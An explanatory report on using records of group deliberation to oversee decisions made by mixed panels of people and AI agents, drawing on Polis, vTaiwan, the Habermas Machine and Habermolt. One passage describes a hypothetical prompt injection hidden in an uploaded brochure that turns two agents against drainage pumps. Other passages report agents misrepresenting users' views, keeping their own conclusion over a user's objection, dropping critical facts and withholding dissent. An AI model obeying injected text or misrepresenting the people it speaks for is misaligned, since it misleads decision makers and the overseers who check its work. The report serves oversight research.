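# Records of group deliberation as a way to oversee decisions made with AI

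## What a deliberation record is and how it could help an overseer

Groups of people and AI agents have begun to discuss questions together and reach joint decisions. An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and can look things up, write and take actions with some independence. A deliberation record is the stored history of such a discussion. It shows who said what and when, what they were replying to, what evidence they used, and how positions changed. For this report, the most important reader of the record is the overseer, a person or body that did not make the decision and is responsible for checking it. Keeping a record uses storage, takes time to read and reduces the participants' privacy. The argument for keeping one anyway is that an overseer who can read the whole discussion may catch mistakes and foul play that can't be seen from the conclusion alone.

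Such mixed settings already exist. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a publicly deployed platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of humans, each starting from the views of the person it represents. In a simpler, invented case, a city panel of five residents and three AI agents spends four weeks on a flood plan. One agent looks up river data, one estimates costs and one drafts text. The panel votes six to two to recommend that the city raise its river wall and put off buying drainage pumps. An auditor who attended none of the meetings must approve the plan before the city spends anything.

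### Minutes, summaries and technical logs

The auditor might receive only minutes. Jim Slaughter's *Minutes*, a guide to the twelfth edition of the American meeting manual Robert's Rules of Order, defines them as a record of "what was done at the meeting NOT what was said". They include the wording of each main motion, the name of the member who moved it and its outcome. The discussion is deliberately left out. USENIX's *Comments on Legal Requirements for Meeting Minutes* warns that minutes may be used in an investigation or a lawsuit, and advises against noting who said what.

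A summary does cover the arguments, but someone has chosen which ones to include. James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget about hiring software, asks what the tool highlighted and what "disappeared into the summary". He distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened, when, and who did it, from a decision trail, which also records the evidence available, the AI system's output, what the human reviewer saw, and what the reviewer accepted or rejected. On the flood panel, the drafting agent writes the summary, so an auditor who relied on it would be checking the agent's work against the agent's own account.

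Technical logs have the opposite fault, since they hold too much and in the wrong order for this purpose. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for logs of AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the authority of a standard. Each entry has a type, such as a user message, a tool call or a reasoning step, and can link to the entry it follows from. A digital signature lets a reader detect later changes. None of the entry types marks an objection or a change of mind, so the auditor would have to reconstruct both from raw messages scattered among file reads and searches.

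Such a log also includes each agent's trace, the part of a record in which an AI system reports its own steps and reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log traces that cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, so that authorised parties can reconstruct a decision. An agent's stated reasons still need checking, and one goal of Birkholz and colleagues' format is to help detect inconsistencies between agents' reasoning traces and their actions.

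Some designs come closer to a deliberation record. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a log that records, for each contribution, an anonymised participant identifier, a role, a time, a round number, the raw text, an optional stance and pointers to evidence. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an audit record for a group of AI modules. It keeps each objection and its source, the support for a proposal in every round, and a rationale that ties the verdict to particular inputs. Zaghouani's fields don't include a link from a reply to the message it answers, which the Internet-Draft can supply. A record that met the full definition would have to combine these designs. Zaghouani's is so far a specification, without results from any implementation.

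The difference matters when an objection is overlooked. Suppose that in the second week a resident who runs a care home pointed out that a higher wall would not stop the water that reaches her street through the drains, and nobody replied. The minutes would contain the motion and the vote. The summary would include her point if the drafting agent judged it important, and the log would contain her words somewhere. With a deliberation record, the auditor could pull up every objection that received no answer, including hers.

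### Error and manipulation

The auditor is looking for errors and, separately, for manipulation. An error is a wrong fact or a dropped objection that nobody intended, while manipulation is someone steering the group by illegitimate means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists detecting inaccurate outputs and spotting malicious manipulation as separate parts of an overseer's work.

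An auditor can catch some errors without the record. Suppose the data agent gave the city's highest flood as 3.1 metres, from an old survey, when a newer survey has 3.6. If the plan states the figure, the auditor can check it against the newer survey. But the care-home owner's objection appears nowhere in the plan, so only someone who was there or who reads the record can know that it is missing. Zaghouani describes a similar omission in an imagined deliberation on city transport with 200 participants. Twelve of them ask for disability access, and the draft statement mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the core of their argument. One of the twelve notices and challenges the clause, but an outside auditor who wasn't there would need the record to notice the omission.

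Manipulation does not require a false statement. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026), guidelines from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives two answers that a chatbot might offer to a question about reducing traffic congestion. One recommends congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, and the other recommends more public transit because it serves all income levels. Both are factually defensible, but they support different policies. If the chatbot produced its framing by default, nobody manipulated the officials who used it, though they still adopted a choice they had not made. The same words would be manipulation if a supplier had secretly arranged the framing, and the text alone may not show which happened.

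The order and timing of messages in a record can help an overseer notice manipulation. For example, a wall builder's brochure, uploaded in good faith by one of the residents, might contain a prompt injection, which is text that human readers cannot see and that instructs AI agents to call pumps unreliable. Within an hour, two of the three agents turn against the pumps without citing new evidence. Each of their messages looks reasonable by itself, but the timing is suspicious. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a decision record suited to such a case, which keeps the external input and the prompt-injection warning together with the dissenting views and the final recommendation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) lists subtler problems that software might flag in a text, including selective quoting, misrepresented citations and buried assumptions. A phone call from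 the wall builder to two of the residents would not appear in the record, so software could not flag it.

### The chain of conditions

For a record to correct a flaw, four things have to happen. The flaw must leave a mark in the record, someone must open the record, the reader must notice the flaw, and the finding must change the decision. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, the share of flaws corrected is their product. With invented figures of 90%, 20%, 50% and 80%:

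0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.072

That is 7.2% of flaws. If someone opens every record and nothing else changes, the share rises to 36%. It would instead rise to 14.4% if readers never missed anything, or to 8% if every flaw left a mark in the record. The table adds more variations, which are also invented.

| Case | Flaw leaves a mark | Someone opens the record | Reader notices | Decision changes | Flaws corrected |
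|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Overseer opens every record | 90% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Overseer opens every record, in a hurry | 90% | 100% | 25% | 80% | 18% |
| Overseer opens a well-chosen fifth of records | 90% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 21.6% |
| Manipulator covers the tracks | 40% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 3.2% |

The 36% figure holds only if readers notice flaws at the same rate when they have five times as many records to read. If hurrying halves that rate, an overseer would catch more flawed decisions by reading only a fifth of the records, if that fifth is chosen well enough to include 60% of them.

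Earlier research on government transparency described a similar chain. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability* (Peixoto, 2013) sets out four steps: officials disclose information, it reaches its intended public, people are able to process it and react, and officials respond or face sanctions. Disclosure is therefore at most a quarter of the process. Kosack and Fung (2014), as summarized by GSDRC, provide some evidence on the final step. They looked at evaluated transparency experiments and found better public services where citizens could choose another provider, or where officials were willing to act on their behalf. Results were mixed where providers faced little competition and did not respond to pressure. Unlike those citizens, the flood auditor has a duty to look and the power to withhold approval. The auditor should therefore be more likely to open the record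 and act on it, provided the city allows time for reading and does not override a refusal.

Gaube and colleagues divide the reader's part into more steps. Overseers need the relevant information, must detect the cue in it and interpret that cue correctly, and must then be able to act, with a workable intervention available. On the flood panel, an auditor could detect that two agents changed sides after the brochure arrived but misinterpret this as an honest change of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A record mainly supplies epistemic access. An auditor whose superior wants the wall finished by spring may have plenty of that but very little causal power. The European Data Protection Supervisor says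 more generally in a briefing, EDPS (2025), that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

To address the problem of unopened records, Helming and Marsh propose that the person who used the chatbot keep a short record of what it contributed and what they accepted or doubted. A designated colleague must then check that record as part of the normal workflow. Someone is far more likely to read two pages than four weeks of messages. But a short record, like a summary, depends on what its writer selects, so it may leave out evidence that the full messages contain. An AI auditor, which searches a record for errors on an overseer's behalf, might ease that trade-off.

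*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) presents an AI agent that lets its user see and correct each step. The paper concludes that meaningful oversight of such agents requires active participation in decisions as they are made, rather than better review afterwards. That seems right for someone working on their own spreadsheet, and it may also suit the five residents, who are already participants. It is poor advice for the flood panel's auditor, who by joining the debate would end up checking a decision that was partly their own.

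The percentages in the table don't measure what the record adds, because an auditor with only the plan would also catch some flaws, such as the outdated flood height. A fair test of the record's benefit would compare what overseers catch when they have the record with what a separate group catches when it sees only the conclusion.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

The chain counts only flawed decisions, but most of the decisions that reach an auditor may be sound, and flagging those does harm. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of flawed decisions they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions they flag. The chain's third figure, 50%, is a hit rate under favourable conditions, because it covers only flaws that left a mark in a record that someone opened. A reviewer who opened every record would flag 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of all flawed decisions.

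Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are flawed, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The reviewer flags 40 of the 50 flawed decisions and 190 of the 950 sound ones. That makes 230 flags, of which 40 are right, or about 17%. In general, if *b* is the share of decisions that are flawed, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

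When flaws are rare, the false alarms outnumber the hits because there are many more sound decisions to flag by mistake. The flags are still informative, since a flagged decision has a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% before the review, and an unflagged one has a 1.3% chance (10 in 770). But a city that reopened every flagged plan would reopen almost five sound plans for each flawed one.

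A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones, since a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything. A reviewer who flags a fifth of all decisions at random has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 20% each, which is no better than flagging decisions without reading the record.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) draws on signal detection theory from psychology, which separates sensitivity from response bias. The raw rates mix the two together. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error, given the same perceived evidence. Suppose a second reviewer is exactly as sensitive as the one above but more reluctant to flag, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the hit rate falls to about 52%. This reviewer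 raises some 73 flags, of which 26 are right, and lets 24 flawed decisions through, compared with 10 for the first reviewer. Which reviewer a city should prefer depends on how much harm a bad flood wall would do compared with a delay.

Langer and colleagues make a theoretical argument about people who check the outputs of AI systems for inaccuracy and unfairness. They point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can check for unfairness. Group discussions raise the same difficulty. It is partly a matter of judgement whether the panel wrongly dropped the care-home owner's objection or thought about it and moved on, and both rates are only as reliable as the list of flaws they are based on.

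### Effects before anyone reads the record

A record might also change the deliberation itself, an effect that the chain does not include. People who expect review may argue more carefully, but they may also speak less freely. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage candid participation, particularly on sensitive issues. The care-home owner might bring photographs of the flooded drains because she knows that an auditor will read her claim, or she might not mention the drains because she fears that her residents' families will read it too.

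## What Polis and vTaiwan keep, and what they leave out

Outsiders can already download the records of many discussions held on Polis, an open-source web application that collects short opinions from large groups and shows who agrees with whom. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) obtained usable data from 271 Polis conversations and studied 119 closely. The best-known conversation comes from vTaiwan, a consultation process started in Taiwan in 2014 that influenced the country's rules for Uber. Polis and vTaiwan keep far more than minutes would. But Polis stores people's positions with very little of the reasoning behind them, and it leaves out several of the organisers' choices that an overseer would want to check.

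### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser poses a question and writes some seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

Polis's developers describe in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) how the software puts votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because people rarely vote on every statement, and the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

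The software then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the rows differ most. People who voted alike end up close together. The filled-in averages pull anyone with few votes towards the centre, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before.

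Finally, the software divides the map into opinion groups with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and checks which one best separates the groups. The display switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

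The Polis map leaves out much of the variation in people's votes. In the Uber conversation, the map's two directions captured 22% and 6.2% of that variation, so Polis formed its groups without almost three-quarters of it.

### Scoring agreement across groups

A large group can outvote a small one, so Polis also calculates a score called group-informed consensus, or group-aware consensus in the paper by Small and colleagues. For a statement *s*, it is

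*C*(*s*) = ∏ (*A*₉ + 1) / (*N*₉ + 2), multiplied over all groups *g*

where *A*₉ is the number of people in group *g* who agreed and *N*₉ is the number who voted at all, including those who passed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the nonprofit that maintains Polis, gives the same definition. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate for a group without votes at one half.

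Suppose that 30 of 40 people in one group agree with a statement, and 2 of 10 in another. Taken together, 32 of 50 agree, or 64%. The score is much lower:

(31/42) × (3/12) ≈ 0.74 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18

The small group's opposition is enough to keep the statement off a list of shared views. For comparison, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which used Polis to gather public views on how a chatbot should behave, reports scores from 0.04 to 0.96, averaging 0.64.

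The score falls as the number of groups rises, so it is not a percentage of people. If 80% of each group agrees, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and about 0.33 with five. The score also depends on who is in which group. The software forms groups from votes on all the statements, so a different grouping could put people who disagree about this one in the same group. In the table, the 50 votes stay the same and only the invented groups change.

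| Grouping of the same 50 voters | Agreement within each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, as above | 30 of 40; 2 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Two equal groups that cut across this question | 16 of 25; 16 of 25 | 0.40 |
| Three groups | 18 of 20; 12 of 20; 2 of 10 | 0.13 |

The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly depending on how participants are grouped, and in *Opinion Group* it accepts that there is no single right way to group them. An overseer who receives only a list of "consensus statements" therefore can't tell how much of the consensus depends on the grouping.

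### What an outsider can recalculate

The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* lists the files that an organiser can release, which identify participants only by number. They include the text of every statement, its author's number, its vote totals and whether moderators accepted it. A separate file records each vote and its time, and another contains the full vote table with each person's opinion group.

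An overseer can use these files to recount the votes, recalculate the consensus scores, and check whether a conclusion holds with a different number of groups or a different minimum number of votes. But the data is easy to misread. The Polis database stores agreement as −1 and the export reverses the sign, so someone working directly from the database could mistake agreement for disagreement and vice versa. Exports also include votes on rejected statements, although the software ignores those votes when it forms groups.

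Reproducing the published groups is harder, because the software builds each update of the map from the previous version and the export preserves only the last one. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported data, but did recalculate the number of groups from the final votes for 112 conversations. The result matched the published number in 70 cases, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Neither number is necessarily better, but published accounts of Polis conversations often lead with the number of groups as if it were a fact about the public.

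An overseer who treated any mismatch as a sign of tampering would flag 42 of these 112 conversations (37.5%), even though the way Polis updates its map is enough to explain the mismatches.

Polis records some votes that nobody cast. It assumes that people agree with the statements they submit and enters an agree vote for them. Gelauff used submitters' other votes to predict their real opinions on 6,980 of these statements, and predicted that they disagreed with 18.5%. Some of those predictions must be wrong, but an overseer can at least remove the automatic votes before recounting.

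The export also lacks a list of what each participant saw. Polis picks the next statement at random, but with unequal chances. Each statement's chance is proportional to

[*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, *a* and *p* are the shares of agree and pass votes (smoothed with the same 1 and 2), and *E* measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map. The last factor gives new statements an advantage that fades as votes come in. Agreement also makes a statement more likely to be shown. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everybody opposed, if *E* is the same for both, because (11/12 ÷ 1/12)² = 121. A minority view could therefore disappear early.

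That was the intended design, but between March 2025 and July 2026 a bug gave all statements an equal chance. Gelauff could see this because Polis's source code is public. An overseer who wants to know what shaped a conversation therefore needs the code that was running at the time as well as the votes. Small and colleagues had earlier disclosed another bug themselves, in which the software counted rejected statements as ones that people had voted on. This weakened the correction for people with few votes.

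### The organiser's choices

Under strict moderation, participants see a new statement only after a moderator accepts it. Without strict moderation, the statement appears at once, and a moderator can remove it later. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" to avoid bias. An overseer can't assume that moderators are benevolent, because their conduct also needs checking.

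Moderators rejected 45% of participants' statements across 112 conversations (16,926 of 37,366, summed from Gelauff's figures). A few very large conversations account for many of these rejections. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants could get through nearly all the statements, and 30% in more open-ended ones. Participants don't learn whether a moderator accepted their statement.

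The data does allow one useful test for bias. If moderators were suppressing unpopular opinions, rejected statements should have drawn more disagreement than others before their removal. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with accepted ones from the same conversations that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements drew 6.7 percentage points more passes but not clearly more disagreement, which fits moderators removing confusing statements better than it fits censorship. The test only covers statements with at least ten votes from other people, so it can't detect a moderator blocking an opinion before anyone saw it.

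The export gives a rejected statement's final status, but not when or why the moderator rejected it. Organisers can't edit a statement, so to reword one they have to reject it and add a replacement, and nothing in the export connects the two. Gelauff looked for signs of such replacements. Of the statements that organisers added during a conversation, 9.8% closely resembled an earlier one from a participant, and only 0.2% resembled a later one. Rewriting probably explains most of that difference, although any single resemblance could be a coincidence.

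Organisers also influence a conversation before it opens, by writing seed statements (a median of 23 in Gelauff's data). Of the votes on those seeds, 29.4% were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' own statements. It's unclear whether organisers deliberately started with contested points or just wrote statements that people found less agreeable. The export shows who wrote each seed, which a summary could easily leave out.

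### Positions without replies

Polis participants can't reply to each other's statements. Small and colleagues left out reply threads because threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. A participant who dislikes a statement can submit a new one, but the record doesn't link the two.

If the care-home owner on the flood panel had used Polis, it would have stored her warning about the drains separately, with a count of everyone who agreed. That record would be better than minutes. An auditor could learn from it that her objection was unpopular, but not whether a wall supporter had answered it, or whether people voted against it because they had evidence or because they didn't understand the drains.

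Connor (2026) takes the criticism further in *Computing consensus*, arguing that Polis turns consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern that software finds in their votes. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city and gave up on Polis after one experiment. His group could see no substantive connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus. Small and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed Polis to map opinion and pass the map on to later stages. The risk for an overseer is that a report presents the map as the outcome of a discussion.

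Moderation can widen the gap. Polis works best when each statement expresses one idea, so moderators have a reason to remove statements that contain an argument. In the Uber conversation, the moderator deleted a statement saying that the company was registered as an IT firm, that its drivers avoided the taxi exam, and that nobody knew who would be responsible after an accident.

### vTaiwan and the Uber case

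In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a Taiwanese government minister, went to an event run by g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers. According to Participedia, she asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The result was vTaiwan. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists four stages: organisers identify and explain an issue (proposal), gather opinions on Polis (opinion), bring people together face to face (reflection), and pass the results on to become law (legislation). *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues including Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister, describes the aim as "rough consensus".

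The Uber conversation, on whether the company's UberX service needed to follow the same laws as taxis, opened for voting in July 2015. Organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach others. Close to 2,000 people took part. Moderation and the minimum-vote rule left 98 of nearly 200 statements and 1,238 participants. Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against it, but both wanted compulsory liability insurance and better taxi services. The opinions gathered online formed the agenda for a public meeting, which g0v filmed and posted on YouTube.

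Sources disagree even on the size of this conversation. The g0v page reports more than 4,000 participants. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes, while *Independent Research* (2022), a set of student notes, copies 4,844 participants and 51,258 votes from the Polis report. Polis separately counts visitors, voters and people who cast enough votes to appear on the map, which could explain some of the difference.

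Moats and Tseng were outsiders who wanted to see how the result came about. The final export wasn't enough, so a data scientist from Polis helped them reconstruct the groups for each of the 30 days. There were four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two by the third. Moats and Tseng then drew networks connecting people to the statements they supported. Many statements had support from both sides, and they concluded that a division into pro-Uber and anti-Uber hid more nuanced positions. But their networks leave out disagree votes, and they accept that the division may show up mainly in those.

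The list of early statements shows that on 30 June, two weeks before official voting, the moderator entered a statement that Uber drivers should have insurance. Small and colleagues say the two sides' agreement on liability insurance emerged from the conversation. The agreement may well be real, but the organisers had already raised the subject.

On the second day, the moderator deleted four statements. Moats and Tseng suggest that they may have been too long, but one reads only "No insurance no protection" in their translation. They think the moderator probably wrote a shorter statement to replace the deleted ones, which said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens needn't give their opinions. By the end, it had more negative votes than any other statement. If the people who wrote the deleted statements had written their own short version, it might have done better, and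 we can't tell from the record whether the moderator's wording was fair to them.

### Faults that outsiders have found

The clearest documented faults come from two reanalyses. Gelauff showed that the published groups can't be reproduced from the exported data and that comment authors' votes on their own comments are recorded automatically. Moats and Tseng raised well-supported doubts about the grouping and the moderator's edits in one famous case. Neither study shows that these faults led a government to make a wrong decision. No documented case has turned up in which an outsider used open Polis or vTaiwan data to expose manipulation or get a recommendation reversed, though Gelauff excluded two conversations because of concerns about vote integrity.

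Other researchers reuse the data without auditing anyone. For example, *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) treats Polis conversations as elections and measures how divided the voters are. No manipulation has been exposed, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since very few people have looked. Access to the data has also been patchy. The Computational Democracy Project disabled exports on its main site for a time in 2020, and in February 2025 nishio's *Uber discussion in Pol.is* noted that the Uber data was "now available", almost ten years after the vote.

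### Transcripts

The public records around vTaiwan fill some of the gaps that Polis leaves, because they show people talking to each other. moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, published a transcript in which Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan tells Tang about plans for a public discussion of a law on AI. It gives every speaker's words in order, so a reader can see how each proposal was answered. The volunteers' chat is also public, in an archive kept by g0v (2018). In July 2018, one volunteer asked whether there was a list of stakeholders for two upcoming focus groups, and another answered the next day that they had written to ask. Decisions about whom to invite shape a consultation, but a Polis export doesn't include them.

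SayIt, a public archive of transcripts, lets readers share a passage with or without its context. Each passage has its own link, so a report could easily link to the exact words behind a claim. The archive describes its contents as exact words, but its *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), from an interview with Tang for Japanese television, is titled a summary. An overseer would need the broadcast to find out what the summary omits.

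These records are also separate. Polis participants are identified only by number, while transcripts name the speakers, so an overseer can't match a person's votes to the arguments they made in a meeting. The anonymity protects participants, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the meeting changed the voters' minds. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that vTaiwan did track shifts in opinion during the discussion at a roundtable on AI law in December 2024.

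### What the government did with the results

The process had an effect in the Uber case, where Moats and Tseng report that Taiwan's transport ministry revised several clauses in its rules after the consultation. vTaiwan's overall record is harder to establish. According to the g0v page, vTaiwan had discussed 26 cases by February 2018, and 80% of them, or about 21, led to "decisive government action", but the page doesn't define "decisive". Yang and Bachmann credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation. Tang, in a transcript on SayIt, says that the process "passed half a dozen laws", along with regulations including those for Uber. Yang and Bachmann's 26 may be the same 26 cases, which would mean that their count of legislation includes cases that did not lead to decisive action.

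The government never had to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, lists the lack of a firm institutional basis among the project's main weaknesses and notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there. Join, a government platform that followed in 2015, has a firmer institutional basis. Administrative regulations require each ministry to have participation officers, according to a summary on SayIt. An overseer who found a flaw in a vTaiwan record could publish it but could not make a ministry respond.

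By 2025, vTaiwan no longer had direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active volunteers whose events draw about 50 people. In it, Cui says the group has no figures on how many policies it has directly shaped. The group instead looks for signs of influence, such as invitations from government agencies, and says some of its feedback was included in the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on the AI law.

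### AI tools and mixed groups

vTaiwan's volunteers now use ChatGPT and Claude to analyse the Polis groups and summarise discussions, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. The volunteers have also used language models to follow how participants' understanding changes during a meeting. Polis itself did not use language models as of mid-2026, Connor reports, although its developers were experimenting with them.

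This still differs considerably from a group with AI agents as members. A Polis export could store an agent's votes like anyone else's, and recounting them would work the same way. But the export has no column for whether a participant is a person or an AI system. An agent could also vote on every statement, while the median person in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session. A more basic problem for the flood panel is that it has eight members, and Polis needs at least dozens of participants.

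vTaiwan has already run into one difficulty that any mixed group could face. At an event on a fraud law, the volunteers had an AI tool rewrite participants' opinions to remove offensive or emotional wording. One opinion used the Mandarin word 車手, which can mean an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for fraudsters. The tool changed it to a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. Anyone who later read only the polished version would be checking votes on something the author hadn't written. To catch the error, an overseer would need the original beside the rewritten text and a note of which tool made the change, and the standard Polis export has room for neither.

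## Tracing an AI-written conclusion back to what was said

The AI tool at vTaiwan's fraud-law event changed one phrase in one opinion. When AI agents speak for people, several rewrites can come between a person's words and the group's conclusion. An AI interviews the person and condenses the answers, agents exchange statements, and an AI drafts the result. Polis avoids most of this because participants vote on statements as other participants wrote them. To trace a sentence in an AI-drafted conclusion to the people behind it, an overseer needs the text from before and after each rewrite.

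### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI drafter is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants write opinions on a question, one language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how far each participant would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the chosen statement and the system revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports on 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani puts the share who preferred the AI statements at more than 56%, so the lead over human mediators was not overwhelming.

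In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces and how inclusive it is. According to Zaghouani's account of the argument, Habermas did not think that deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Other critics object that participants can't see whose views shaped which phrases. This objection matters most to an overseer because high endorsement of a statement is poor evidence that nothing was lost. A participant may well prefer a clear, balanced statement that leaves out her own point.

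### From a person's words to an agent's opinion

In the Habermas Machine, people still write their own opinions. Habermolt also delegates this task to each user's agent, which interviews the user and stores what it learns in a free-text memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, then picks the winning statement.

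Deliberations on Habermolt have no rounds and no automatic end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. It does the same whenever a user edits something. The group's conclusion can therefore change overnight, and an overseer would need to know which version was in force when somebody acted on it.

Content can go missing as early as the interview. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. Asking about children's mental health online draws the parent towards a ban, while asking whether the state should decide what teenagers do online draws them away from one. This is an illustration from the platform's builders, not an experiment, but it is a good reason to store the interviewer's questions with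 the answers.

The agent then condenses the interview into an opinion. Habermolt's instructions require the opinion to open with a clear claim and forbid hedges such as "however" and any attempt to present both sides. These rules are meant to capture the user's actual position instead of a bland summary, but they may also remove qualifications that are part of that position.

Users' corrections suggest that this does happen. One correction changed an agent's description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. Other users added a consideration that their agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave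 up.

These patterns come from only 15 critiques and nine saved revisions, and about half of the critiques followed an email that pointed users to actions with a high risk of misrepresentation. They therefore show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agent had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agent submitted or may never have looked at it.

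When a user corrects something, the platform can't distinguish between an agent that misrepresented the user and a user who changed their mind. An auditor would treat those two cases very differently. Correcting the agent's memory also doesn't change the opinions it already gave in similar deliberations. *Habermolt* proposes splitting the memory into separate entries that can be traced to the contributions they shaped, which the current block of text doesn't allow.

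There is also some evidence that agents fill gaps with their own defaults. When agents wrote opinions from memory alone, the opinions in a deliberation resembled each other more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and users who were interviewed may differ from those who weren't. Still, an auditor would be wrong to count those 36 opinions as 36 people agreeing.

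### What agents lose by talking to each other

The agents leave out facts once they start discussing an issue. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background of 1,754 ethical dilemmas and news issues into short facts and marked as critical those that could change someone's judgement. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then let the agents discuss for three rounds.

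Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly every critical fact. By the third round, they had lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of these facts, depending on the language model, the topic and which agents could see each other's statements. Agents built on GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts when discussing news issues. They lost 19.2% over three rounds without interacting, so most of the loss came from the discussion. The remaining facts were on average more abstract than the lost ones. Mixing models from three companies slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

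Some of this loss is ordinary, since every summary leaves something out. But when Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the surviving facts, it rated them as giving a misleading picture of the issue for 64.5% of the ethical dilemmas and 58.4% of the news issues. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because they rest on a language model's judgement.

The facts are missing from the agents' later statements, but a full record would still have them in the first round. An auditor could list the facts from the opening statements and check which are missing from the conclusion. Wan and colleagues suggest that agents keep a shared ledger of evidence, though they did not test one.

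No record helps with an objection that nobody voiced. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models agents that disagree and keep quiet about it. Discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the rate of withholding is below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

where *γ* is the net rate at which agents move towards the correct answer and *a* is the rate at which they adopt an answer that another agent has stated. With invented rates of 0.2 and 0.3, *c*\* is 0.4, so a group that withholds half of its dissent would stay stuck with a wrong majority. In tests, discussion improved accuracy less when agents withheld more, and telling them not to withhold dissent made it more useful. On the flood panel, the city could ask each member, human or AI, for a written view before the discussion opens. The auditor could then see who had arrived with doubts and never raised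 them.

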